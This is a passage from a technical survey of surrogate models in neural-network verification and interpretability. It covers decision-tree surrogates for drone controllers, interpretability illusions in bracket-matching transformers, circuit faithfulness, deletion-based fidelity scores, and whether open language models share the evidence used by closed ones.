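The location of the disagreements can't explain the whole result either. A full run of five drones contains about 21 disagreements, and about 7% of them, or 1.5 per run, occur close to another drone. Yet the collision figures differ by only one run in a thousand, so most of these disagreements must be harmless, or their effects must cancel out. Two drones passing each other may have several safe moves, and it doesn't matter if the tree and the network output different ones.

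A result that Bastani and colleagues prove for rewards makes this precise. Applied to collisions, it becomes

$$p_g - p_f = \sum_{t=1}^{H} E\left[C_t(s_t, g(s_t)) - C_t(s_t, f(s_t))\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state the surrogate reaches at step $t$, and $C_t(s,a)$ is the probability of a collision if the system takes action $a$ there and the network takes over afterwards. Wherever the two agree, the term is zero. The total difference is therefore the number of disagreements multiplied by the average change in risk from each. In the drone study, 0.1 points spread over 21 disagreements is about 0.005 points each. A surrogate with a hundredth as many disagreements would do more damage if each one raised the risk by 1 point.

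An engineer can't assume disagreements will be this harmless. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn tasks from demonstrations. They call a state critical if a small error in the action there makes failure much more likely. To find such states, they trained a second program to cause failures by slightly disturbing the robot's movements. When a robot was trained in the ordinary way to stack cubes, its errors tended to be larger in the critical states.

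Ciftci and colleagues then retrained the robots with more weight on critical states. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, and success on cube stacking rose from 68% to 91%. On a fourth task, peg insertion, ordinary training had already made the robot fairly accurate in critical states, and the extra weight made no real difference.

The choice of weights matters a great deal. When the researchers gave more weight to states where the robot's hand was near the object, average success fell to 2%. One of the most critical moments in hammering a nail came as the hand lined up to grip the hammer, before anything had visibly gone wrong. Distance may be a better guide for drones on a grid, since two drones more than two cells apart can't collide on the next move, but an earlier disagreement can still send them towards each other.

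### Simulating the network directly

The strongest evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide comes from simulating the networks directly. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of 10,000 episodes, plus or minus about 0.09 percentage points. This is well below the 1% limit, and the estimate doesn't depend on a tree, a Markov chain or any assumption about neighbours. The trees add little to the safety case for the properties that Farooq and Iqbal simulated. The argument that the trees' results also hold for the networks on other properties depends on those simulations.

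An engineer can also read the tree branches that lead to a collision, which have 8 to 15 nodes according to the study, and look for a bad rule. PRISM can use the trees to recalculate the probabilities for different starting positions, although the trees may match the networks less well there.

A model checker would be more valuable for much rarer events. Showing by simulation, with 95% confidence, that collisions happen in fewer than one run in a million takes about 3 million runs without a collision. PRISM can calculate such small probabilities directly for a tree. But to transfer the result to the network with the worst-case bound, even a single drone's tree could disagree with its network on at most one decision in 200 million. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists rare events over long runs and systems of several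 agents among the field's open problems.

Some methods strengthen the link without a full over-approximation. Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing each estimated probability with a range, and expect this to raise the calculated collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) copies a large controller into several small ones and verifies those. It then measures how far the large controller's actions or paths depart from theirs, and widens the verified range of paths by a statistical margin, much as Li and colleagues did with predicted distances for a self-driving car. A margin based on paths reflects how far apart the two controllers end up, which bears more directly on collisions than how often they choose different actions.

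## Does agreement hold on unfamiliar inputs?

Engineers usually fit a surrogate to ordinary inputs, then use it on unusual ones, such as a new kind of attack or a situation nobody has tested. Close encounters between drones were dangerous, but they did occur in the runs that Farooq and Iqbal used to measure fidelity. Inputs outside the usual range are a harder problem, because a fidelity score may be irrelevant to them.

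Suppose a surrogate and its network disagree on a share $e$ of ordinary inputs, and no input is more than $r$ times as common in a new setting as in the old one. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{disagree}) \le r e$$

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with its network on 1% of inputs in the old setting, and no input is more than 5 times as likely in the new setting as in the old one. Then they disagree on at most 5% of inputs in the new setting. But if the new setting contains inputs that never occurred in the old one, there is no such bound, and only experiments can show how well the surrogate does.

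### A transformer that matches brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (ICML 2024) reported such an experiment in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sentences made of 20 types of bracket. Every opening bracket has a matching closing one, and the nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. The 200,000 training sentences were nested at most 10 deep. The test was to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening ones.

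The network has two layers with one attention head each. An attention head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each earlier one, and draws most of its information from the positions whose keys match the query best. In this network, the first layer seems to calculate the nesting depth. The second uses it to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues built surrogates by simplifying the second head in three ways:

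- Principal directions: find the few directions in which the queries and keys of 1,000 training sentences vary most, and discard the rest.
- Clustering: sort those queries and keys into groups, and replace each one with the centre of its group.
- All-or-nothing attention: give all the weight to the best-matching position instead of spreading it. This method uses no data.

They compared the surrogates with the network on familiar and unfamiliar structures, where a structure is the pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type:

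| Test sentences | Network's accuracy | Principal directions and clustering | All-or-nothing attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar structures | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| Unseen structures | Nearly perfect | Less accurate than the network | Close match |
| Greater depth than in training | About 75% | Less accurate than the network | Slightly more accurate than the network |

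A surrogate that used only four of 32 directions matched nearly 100% of the network's predictions on familiar structures but diverged clearly from it on unseen ones. Relying on this surrogate would lead someone to underestimate the network, which is dangerous when checking for a harmful ability. A surrogate with all-or-nothing attention would instead lead them to overestimate the network on more deeply nested brackets. In some of its errors there, the network gives the most weight to the right bracket but too much to others, and the surrogate removes this weakness by putting all the weight on one bracket.

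The test on familiar structures was unusually easy because its longest sentence had only 30 symbols. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sentences from the training distribution, almost all had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with unseen structures. An ordinary fidelity test on a random sample would therefore have revealed much of the first gap, but not the errors at greater depth, because the training distribution contains no sentences that deep.

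### Why simplification loses what the network needs

The data used to build the surrogate may be one cause. If the network represents depths above 10 along directions that shallower sentences hardly use, a surrogate built from 1,000 shallow sentences will miss those directions. But this can't easily explain the failures on unseen structures, because the 1,000 sentences came from the same distribution as the fresh ones.

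Another cause suggested by Friedman and colleagues is that a network may represent an important feature only weakly. The method keeps the principal directions, along which the network's representations vary most, so it drops weak features first, even when the network depends on them.

Suppose each bracket's key consists of two numbers. The first is +3 at odd depths and −3 at even depths, and the second is half the depth. If depths 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the first number accounts for 98% of the variance, so a surrogate limited to one direction keeps only that number. After `( [ ]`, the surrogate correctly predicts `)` as the next closing bracket, because `(` is the only opening bracket at an odd depth. After `( [ { } ]`, the correct answer is again `)`, but the surrogate predicts `}` because `{` is now the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth.

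The real errors looked similar. On unseen structures, the surrogates tended to attend to positions an even number of places from the right one, and the network's queries and keys strongly encode whether the depth is odd or even. On deeper sentences, a surrogate with eight directions often failed at depths 11 and 12, where the network succeeded.

### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character of Java functions nested at most three deep. They separately reduced each head to its principal directions and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, including only characters that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the difference was statistically significant.

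Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap. In code written by people, the context often contains other clues about which bracket comes next, so simplifying a head may do less damage. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords.

One head stood out because reducing it from 64 directions to 16 cut agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the unseen languages. It seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The poor agreement on Java would have been enough to raise doubts about this surrogate, but an average over all heads and characters could have hidden the problem.

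Agreement does hold on some unfamiliar inputs. In a third task, the networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. There was no visible gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and only a small one for longer sequences.

### Tests on larger language models

These networks were tiny, and their designers simplified only one head at a time. Researchers have since found similar failures in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is still small for 2026.

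Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers extract to explain how it performs a task. To test a circuit, they neutralise the rest of the network and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with the circuit's parts neutralised too. A score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the network's preference.

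One study extracted circuits from GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for variants of the same task, then tested each circuit on another variant. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. Any drop larger than the estimated noise counted as a failure, so some failures may be mild, but others were large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit extracted from Qwen for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

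*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a related failure in sparse autoencoders and linear probes on new combinations of familiar concepts. A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of activations. In the paper's example, a probe for one concept instead tracks another because the two always occurred together in the training data.

Some evidence from familiar inputs does help predict behavior on unfamiliar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings that fit two rules: equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and proper nesting. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed on strings such as `))((`, which satisfy only the first rule. Networks with an attention head that tracked nesting violations on familiar strings were more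 likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones.

However, the attention heads that helped predict a network's behaviour often did not produce it. When the researchers flattened the attention in networks with the most common kind of violation-tracking head, accuracy on the nesting rule rose. The effects of this change on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). An internal pattern can therefore help forecast behaviour without producing it, but the researchers needed a large population of comparable networks to learn what the pattern predicted.

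*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for causal evidence. Features with a causal role in a language model's answers were better than features chosen without regard to cause at predicting whether the model would be right on unfamiliar inputs.

### Wider data or narrower claims

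Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the surrogate on more varied data would reduce some gaps, for example if the clusters included deeper sentences. But this may not help with weakly represented features, and it can make the surrogate harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues extracted one Llama circuit from a mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as circuits for each task alone. But 15% of its connections came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit, so it appears to combine two mechanisms, though someone who saw only the high scores might think it was a single mechanism.

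Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that unfamiliar text changes the main directions a model uses, so a surrogate fitted to the old directions loses information. They compared retraining sparse autoencoders and transcoders (which replicate a block's output from its input) on 100 million tokens of new text with realigning them using about 2,000 unlabelled activation samples.

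The results below are for GPT-2 on prompts designed to induce false statements. They show how much the model's prediction loss changes when the surrogate's output replaces the real activations, so lower is better:

| Surrogate | Unchanged | Retrained | Realigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder | 0.047 | 0.276 | 0.001 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.002 |

Retraining made the transcoder much worse, so more relevant data is not enough by itself. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that an autoencoder trained on text unfamiliar to its model can pick up quirks of the text instead of patterns in the model. The paper therefore uses text that the model generated itself. Realignment worked well on GPT-2, but on Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the change in loss only from 0.065 to 0.060. It also needs samples from the new setting, which are not available before that setting occurs.

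The other option is to limit the claim to inputs like those tested. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, do this for sparse autoencoders with the bound

$$R(M) \le R(S) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

Here $R(M)$ is the language model's average prediction loss, and $R(S)$ is that loss when a surrogate replaces one layer's activations using only features found in a calibration sample. $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss from using the unrestricted surrogate, $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. With margins added for sampling error, the bounds were useful for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

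The bound is "useful" only in the sense that it beats a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing the language model directly gives a tighter bound, but their purpose is to check how much predictive information the surrogate preserves. The guarantee also holds only for new samples from the same distribution, so it does not cover the unfamiliar cases for which a safety engineer may have wanted a surrogate.

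### Fidelity tests that create unfamiliar inputs

Even a test on ordinary inputs can make them unfamiliar by deleting parts of them. Deletion tests, like the one Colin and colleagues used for heatmaps, treat a drop in the network's confidence as a sign that the deleted part was important. But the network may never have seen an input with such gaps, so its confidence may drop only because the input is strange. LIME has a similar weakness because it also uses variants of the input with parts missing.

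Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, examined this flaw in networks that process graphs, such as molecules with their atoms and bonds. An explanation for these networks is a small part of the graph. One common score measures how much the network's confidence drops when that part is removed, and another measures the drop when only that part is kept. In a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, the true explanation is a nitro group with two bonds. A network trained on whole molecules may give an arbitrary answer for those two bonds alone.

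Their correction changes less of the graph at a time. If $S_\alpha$ is a random selection of the explanation's edges, each included with probability $\alpha$, the corrected removal score is

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha,+} = E\left[f_y(G) - f_y(G - S_\alpha)\right]$$

where $f_y(G)$ is the network's probability for the label $y$ of the graph $G$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the old score, while setting it to 0 leaves the graph intact and gives every explanation a score of zero. Zheng and colleagues used 0.1. For the second score, they kept the explanation and a random 90% of the other edges.

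To test the scores, they damaged true explanations to different degrees and checked whether greater damage lowered the score. A perfect removal score would have a rank correlation of −1 with the amount of damage. GCN and GIN are two common designs of graph network:

| Dataset | GCN, old score | GCN, corrected | GIN, old score | GIN, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
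| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The correction worked in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, both scores ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order, and Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because GIN generalises poorly on that task. The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares only six levels of damage and averages over many explanations. The correction also doesn't stop an explanation that includes the whole graph from getting a perfect score.

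Deletion causes similar problems in language models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of words that an attribution rated highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other texts. They counted how often the kept words preserved more of the model's prediction than the same number of randomly chosen words, so a useless attribution would beat random selection about 50% of the time. For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same attribution method beat random selection 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For long film reviews, the rate was higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%).

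When words were deleted, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than selecting words at random. A raw score can hide this, because removing almost any words changes the output. If words are replaced instead, the new words may also be misleading. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend reporting both results and treating a large difference between them as a sign of uncertainty.

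A softer test blanks out words at random, with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this can favour methods that give every word a high score. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.3, the first keeps twice as many words and may look better for that reason alone. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model still processes text with whole words blanked out.

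*F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the network on incomplete inputs so that they become familiar, and reports better evaluations than earlier methods on several types of data. Basu and Chakraborty object that this no longer tests the deployed network. The fine-tuned network is itself a surrogate for it, and the two may rely on different parts of the input.

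## Do models that give the same answers use the same evidence?

An open language model that researchers study to learn about a closed one may give the same answers as the closed model but use different evidence. Chlenski and colleagues call this the surrogate problem. They measured how closely eleven language models agree on their answers, the evidence behind those answers, and internal signals.

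### What two log-probabilities reveal

Suppose a prompt contains a passage and a question about it, which the model must answer with "true" or "false". Just before answering, the model holds its reading of the prompt in a long list of numbers, the final internal state $z$. Each token $t$ in its vocabulary has a fixed list of the same length, $u_t$. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's score, $z \cdot u_t$, then turns all the scores into probabilities:

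$$\log P(t \mid x) = z \cdot u_t - \log \sum_s e^{z \cdot u_s}$$

The last term is the same for every token, so subtracting one log-probability from another removes it:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v$$

This difference, the log-odds, is positive if the model favours "true" and negative if it favours "false". With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, it is the logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. In geometric terms, it is the projection of $z$ onto the direction $v$, multiplied by the length of $v$. An outsider who sees only two log-probabilities therefore learns how far the closed model's internal state lies along one direction, which happens to be the one that decides between the two answers. (Chlenski and colleagues actually add up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE",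 so for them the formula is a close approximation.)

To find out how much a sentence matters, they delete it and run the model again. The sentence's attribution is the change in the log-odds:

$$\Delta \ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}) = \Delta z_i \cdot v = \|\Delta z_i\| \, \|v\| \cos(\Delta z_i, v)$$

If deleting the sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.1 to 0.5, the sentence's attribution is +1.6, so it was pushing the model towards "true". The right-hand side separates two factors: how far the deletion moves the internal state, and whether that movement points along $v$. A deletion can move the state a long way without changing the answer if the movement is at right angles to $v$.

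### Four levels of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues compare a surrogate with its target on four levels:

- **Prediction fidelity** compares the two models' log-odds over all prompts.
- **Attribution fidelity** compares the effects of deleting each part of each prompt.
- **Mechanistic fidelity** compares an internal signal, such as how much attention each sentence receives. It requires access to the internals of both models.
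- **Cross-level fidelity** compares an internal signal of the surrogate with the attributions of the target. It requires only the surrogate's internals, so researchers can calculate it for a closed target that returns log-probabilities.

For yes-or-no tasks, each of these measures is a squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 if there is no linear relationship. A prediction fidelity of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the models give the same answer to 70% of prompts.

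Five of the eleven models were open: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-8B. The researchers used the other six through an interface and treated them as closed. Those six were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models, although the Llama weights are public. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages with true-or-false questions. The researchers also used ANLI, where a model judges whether a statement follows from a text, WinoGrande, where it chooses which of two options fills a blank, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading exams.

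| Test | Predictions | Attributions | Attention, open models only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 |
| ANLI, three difficulty levels | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 | 0.948 to 0.950 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 |

These are medians over pairs of models. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers and need a generalised version of the squared correlation, so their figures are not on the same scale as the others. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the case that matters for the surrogate problem, the BoolQ medians were lower, at 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions.

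Random noise explains very little of the shortfall in attributions. The researchers ran every model five more times on BoolQ and found that, with noise alone, any pair could still reach an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913. Noise doesn't explain the drop for single words either, because the open models give identical results on every run and their attribution fidelity still fell from 0.399 to 0.165. They agreed moderately on how far deleting a word moved the internal state (0.538), but hardly at all on whether it moved towards "true" or "false" (0.019). Highlighting the words that mattered to an open model, and presenting them as the words that mattered to a closed one, is much less justified than doing the same with sentences.

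Some of the measured agreement has nothing to do with evidence. For example, deleting the question tends to move any model away from its original answer. To measure such effects, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among prompt parts with the same role and position, taken from prompts with the same correct answer and the same pair of answers from the two models. The shuffled attributions still had a fidelity of 0.175, almost all of it due to the questions. On passage sentences alone, fidelity was only 0.017 with shuffling and 0.404 without it. The latter is probably the best single estimate of how much two models rely on the same evidence.

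Closed models returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of "true", "false" could be missing from the list. The researchers left out such cases, which removed about a quarter of the deletions for pairs that included GPT-4.1. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about the answers closed models are most confident in.

Agreement was weaker still when the researchers changed the instructions instead of the evidence. They gave the models ten alternative sets of instructions for 400 ANLI prompts and recorded how the log-odds shifted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 under the new instructions, but the fidelity of their shifts was only 0.095. Shift fidelity averaged 0.092 over all pairs of models, compared with a median of 0.145 when the researchers deleted parts of the same prompts.

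*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) reports low overlap in the most important words even between three sizes of Llama 2. The study measured overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two lists of three words that share one word score 0.2. The average for the three most important words was between 0.17 and 0.21 with LIME and between 0.26 and 0.57 with SHAP. LIME's random sampling may account for part of the low overlap. Chlenski and colleagues found that median attribution fidelity on BoolQ was only slightly higher within families (0.489) than across them (0.439).

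### Consistent attention, little explanation

Two models that attend to the same parts of a prompt do not necessarily work in the same way. The open models attended to the same sentences, with a median fidelity of 0.904, and this included the smallest Qwen model, whose answers had little in common with those of the others. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

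A signal can be consistent across models without being informative. If every model attends most to the question, their attention patterns will match closely, but the patterns will not show which sentences pushed the answer towards "true" and which towards "false".

Attributions can be negative but attention can't, which biases the comparison slightly against attention. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also compared attention with the absolute size of each attribution. Average attention then explained 20% of the variation over whole prompts and 14% on passage sentences, or 11% after adjusting for sentence length. So attention carries some information about how much a sentence matters, but not much.

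The results also depend on how researchers combine attention scores. They can average them over all layers and heads, or use rollout, which traces how attention passes information from layer to layer. Each method gives similar scores across models (agreement is 0.904 for averaging and 0.861 for rollout), but the two methods' scores are almost uncorrelated. Agreement between models therefore doesn't show which method, if either, identifies the evidence the models use.

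*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) found a milder gap. Across 16 models from six families, the rank correlation between two models was 0.77 for the attention each token received and between 0.48 and 0.63 for the token's influence, which the study estimated from gradients in three ways. These figures look higher than the BoolQ figures partly because the BoolQ figures are squared correlations and these are not.

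The distance that deleting a sentence moves the surrogate's internal state predicted the size of the target's attributions much better than attention did. On passage sentences, this distance explained 42.5% of the variation in size. Over whole prompts it explained only 10.8%, because deleting an instruction moves the state a lot but changes the answer very little. This is evidence that some internal measurements transfer, but the distance has limited practical value. Measuring it requires deleting the sentence, and anyone who has done that can also read off the surrogate's own attribution, which shows the direction of the effect as well as its size.

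### Why pooling inflates agreement on predictions

Most of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes from mixing questions whose right answer is "true" with questions whose right answer is "false", so the gap does not by itself show that models agree more on answers than on evidence. Competent models tend to have positive log-odds when the right answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". On a chart of one model's log-odds against another's, the prompts therefore form two clusters, and the distance between the clusters produces a high correlation even if the models' log-odds are uncorrelated within each one.

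Suppose half the answers are true. Both models have average log-odds of $m$ on those prompts and $-m$ on the rest, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each group. If $\rho$ is the correlation within a group, the correlation over all prompts is

$$r = \frac{m^2 + \rho \sigma^2}{m^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $m = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0$, $r$ is 0.8 and the prediction fidelity is 0.64, entirely because both models tend to give the right answers. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the offset of $m$ or $-m$ cancels and can't inflate the result in the same way.

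Chlenski and colleagues recalculated both scores for each group of BoolQ prompts:

| Prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly closes, and it disappears when that answer is "false". When both models also answer correctly, the gap reverses in almost every pair, so the models agree more about which sentences matter than about which questions deserve more confidence.

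The reversal also has a statistical cause. Selecting prompts that both models get right leaves only log-odds on one side of zero, and narrowing the range usually lowers a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues present the result on these prompts as a diagnostic alongside the pooled results, not as a replacement for them. In an earlier abstract for ICML, they wrote that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour. In the November 2026 version, they say only that the pooled score is substantially higher, and report the reversal in the next sentence.

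The two scores are therefore not on a common scale, so subtracting one from the other means little. The attribution scores are still informative on their own, because even when both models answer correctly, one model's attributions leave nearly half the variation in the other's unexplained.

Despite this criticism, the pooled prediction score can help in choosing a model. Over the 55 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with attribution fidelity. Someone who picks the open model with the highest prediction fidelity would therefore usually get one of the best for attributions as well, at least on BoolQ. The smallest Qwen model was poor on both scores, which probably strengthens the correlation. But the user can't tell from the prediction score how good the chosen model's explanations are.

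### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

A surrogate can also work well on some prompts even when it works poorly on average. The best open surrogate for GPT-4o was Qwen 2.5-14B, and the researchers looked for a way to tell when to trust it. For each prompt, they found the sentence in the passage that pushed Qwen most strongly towards its own answer, and called the size of that push Qwen's support. Calculating it requires no access to GPT-4o.

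On the third of prompts with the highest support, the most influential passage sentence was the same for Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On the high-support prompts, a sentence picked at random would match GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time. A better baseline, picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question, matches it 63% of the time, so much of Qwen's success doesn't require a language model.

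The pattern held for all six closed models, with match rates of 76% to 86% on high-support prompts and 43% to 53% on the rest. Two closed models matched each other about as often, at 78% and 49%, so Qwen's evidence predicted a closed model's evidence about as well as another closed model's would have.

Confidence was a much worse guide than support. These are the median results for Qwen over the six targets:

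| Prompts ranked by | Same top sentence, top third | Same top sentence, rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen's support | 82% | 49% |
| Qwen's confidence | 57% | 61% |
| Target's confidence | 66% | 58% |

A model can be very confident without relying on any one sentence. This often happens when the right answer is "false" because the passage never mentions something, so there is no single sentence whose deletion would reveal the evidence. Qwen answered "true" on more than four-fifths of the high-support prompts, and on the few where it answered "false", the match was only 53% to 68%.

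For safety work, the results on errors are more worrying. When a closed model answered wrongly, its top sentence matched Qwen's on 66% to 80% of high-support prompts if Qwen made the same mistake, but on only 40% to 49% if Qwen answered correctly, which is no better than on low-support prompts. Qwen is therefore a poor guide to mistakes it doesn't share. An investigator couldn't detect this problem from Qwen's strong support for its answer alone, but could by comparing the two models' answers.

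### Reconciling the results with successful proxies

These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that cheap models can be used to explain expensive ones with over 90% of the usual fidelity. Much of the difference may come from what the two studies measure. Liu and colleagues score how well an explanation predicts answers on prompts where the two models agree, whereas Chlenski and colleagues compare the size and sign of each sentence's effect, whether or not that effect changes the answer.

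A surrogate can do perfectly by the measure of Liu and colleagues and badly by that of Chlenski and colleagues. Suppose two models both have log-odds of 3 in favour of "true", and the effects of three sentences simply add up:

| Sentence | Effect in the target | Effect in the surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The log-odds of both models stay at 0.5 or above whichever sentences an experimenter deletes, so both models always answer "true". An explanation of the surrogate predicts all of the target's answers, but a rule that always predicts "true" would too. The attribution fidelity is 0.08, and the sentence that matters most is different for each model.

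Whether models use the same evidence also depends on the task. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, also delete one source at a time, but they measure the change in the log-probability of the large model's response. The small model doesn't have to produce that response itself, so it can't go wrong by preferring another answer. The attributions of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated highly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions with several paragraphs of text each. When they used small models to discard half the sources, they kept 90% of the important ones. Such tasks resemble the high-support prompts on which Qwen did well, because only a few sources strongly influence the response.

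An experiment could separate the effects of definition and task, because Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o appear in the studies of both Chlenski and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. It would run both models on the same BoolQ passages and exam questions, with the same deletions of single sentences and random groups of sentences. For every prompt, the experimenters would then calculate:

- how often an explanation of Qwen predicts GPT-4o's answer after a deletion;
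- how often a rule that assumes the answer never changes predicts it;
- the squared correlation between the two models' attributions;
- whether the two models have the same top sentence.

They would report the results with and without the prompts on which the models disagree, and separately for high and low support. If Qwen's explanations predicted answers well but hardly better than the rule, and the attributions correlated poorly, the favourable results would mostly be due to the scoring method. If the attributions also correlated well on the exam questions, the difference would be due to the tasks.

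Part of this needs no new queries. Liu and colleagues have released their models' outputs for 1,000 altered versions of each prompt, including the scores for the first token of the answer. Anyone could use the sentiment data to fit a linear model to each language model's log-odds, then correlate the weights across the language models. Deleting single sentences would still require new runs of GPT-4o, as would testing prompts chosen because GPT-4o gets them wrong.

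## Do stability and granularity scores predict usefulness?

A surrogate's explanations can be consistent without being informative, as can the attention patterns of the open language models. For example, a surrogate would be perfectly stable but useless if it gave the same explanation for every input.

A common measure of instability is max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation $E$ when the input $x$ moves by a distance of at most $r$:

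$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|E(x') - E(x)\|$$

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that a constant explanation minimises max-sensitivity, even if it is nonsense. Suppose a network computes $|x|$. Its output falls as $x$ rises towards zero and grows afterwards, so a correct explanation of the effect of $x$ switches from −1 to +1 at zero and has a max-sensitivity of 2 near that point. An explanation that always reports an effect of 0 gets a perfect score, although it is wrong on both sides of zero.

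An attacker can often flip a real network's prediction with a tiny change to the input, which is why *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) calls it debatable whether explanations should barely react to small changes. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a strict limit on how fast explanations may change makes them insensitive to all small changes, including those that alter the prediction.

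Whether instability is a fault depends on its cause. If two LIME runs on the same input give different explanations, the random sampling must be the cause, since the network hasn't changed. But if the explanations of two similar inputs differ, the network may treat those inputs differently. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes this point about inputs near a decision boundary.

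Stability is more valuable when the explanation is already correct. A network's gradient at a point $x_0$ gives the exact effect of each feature there, but nothing about the effects further away. If the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ within a distance $r$, then for every $x$ in that region

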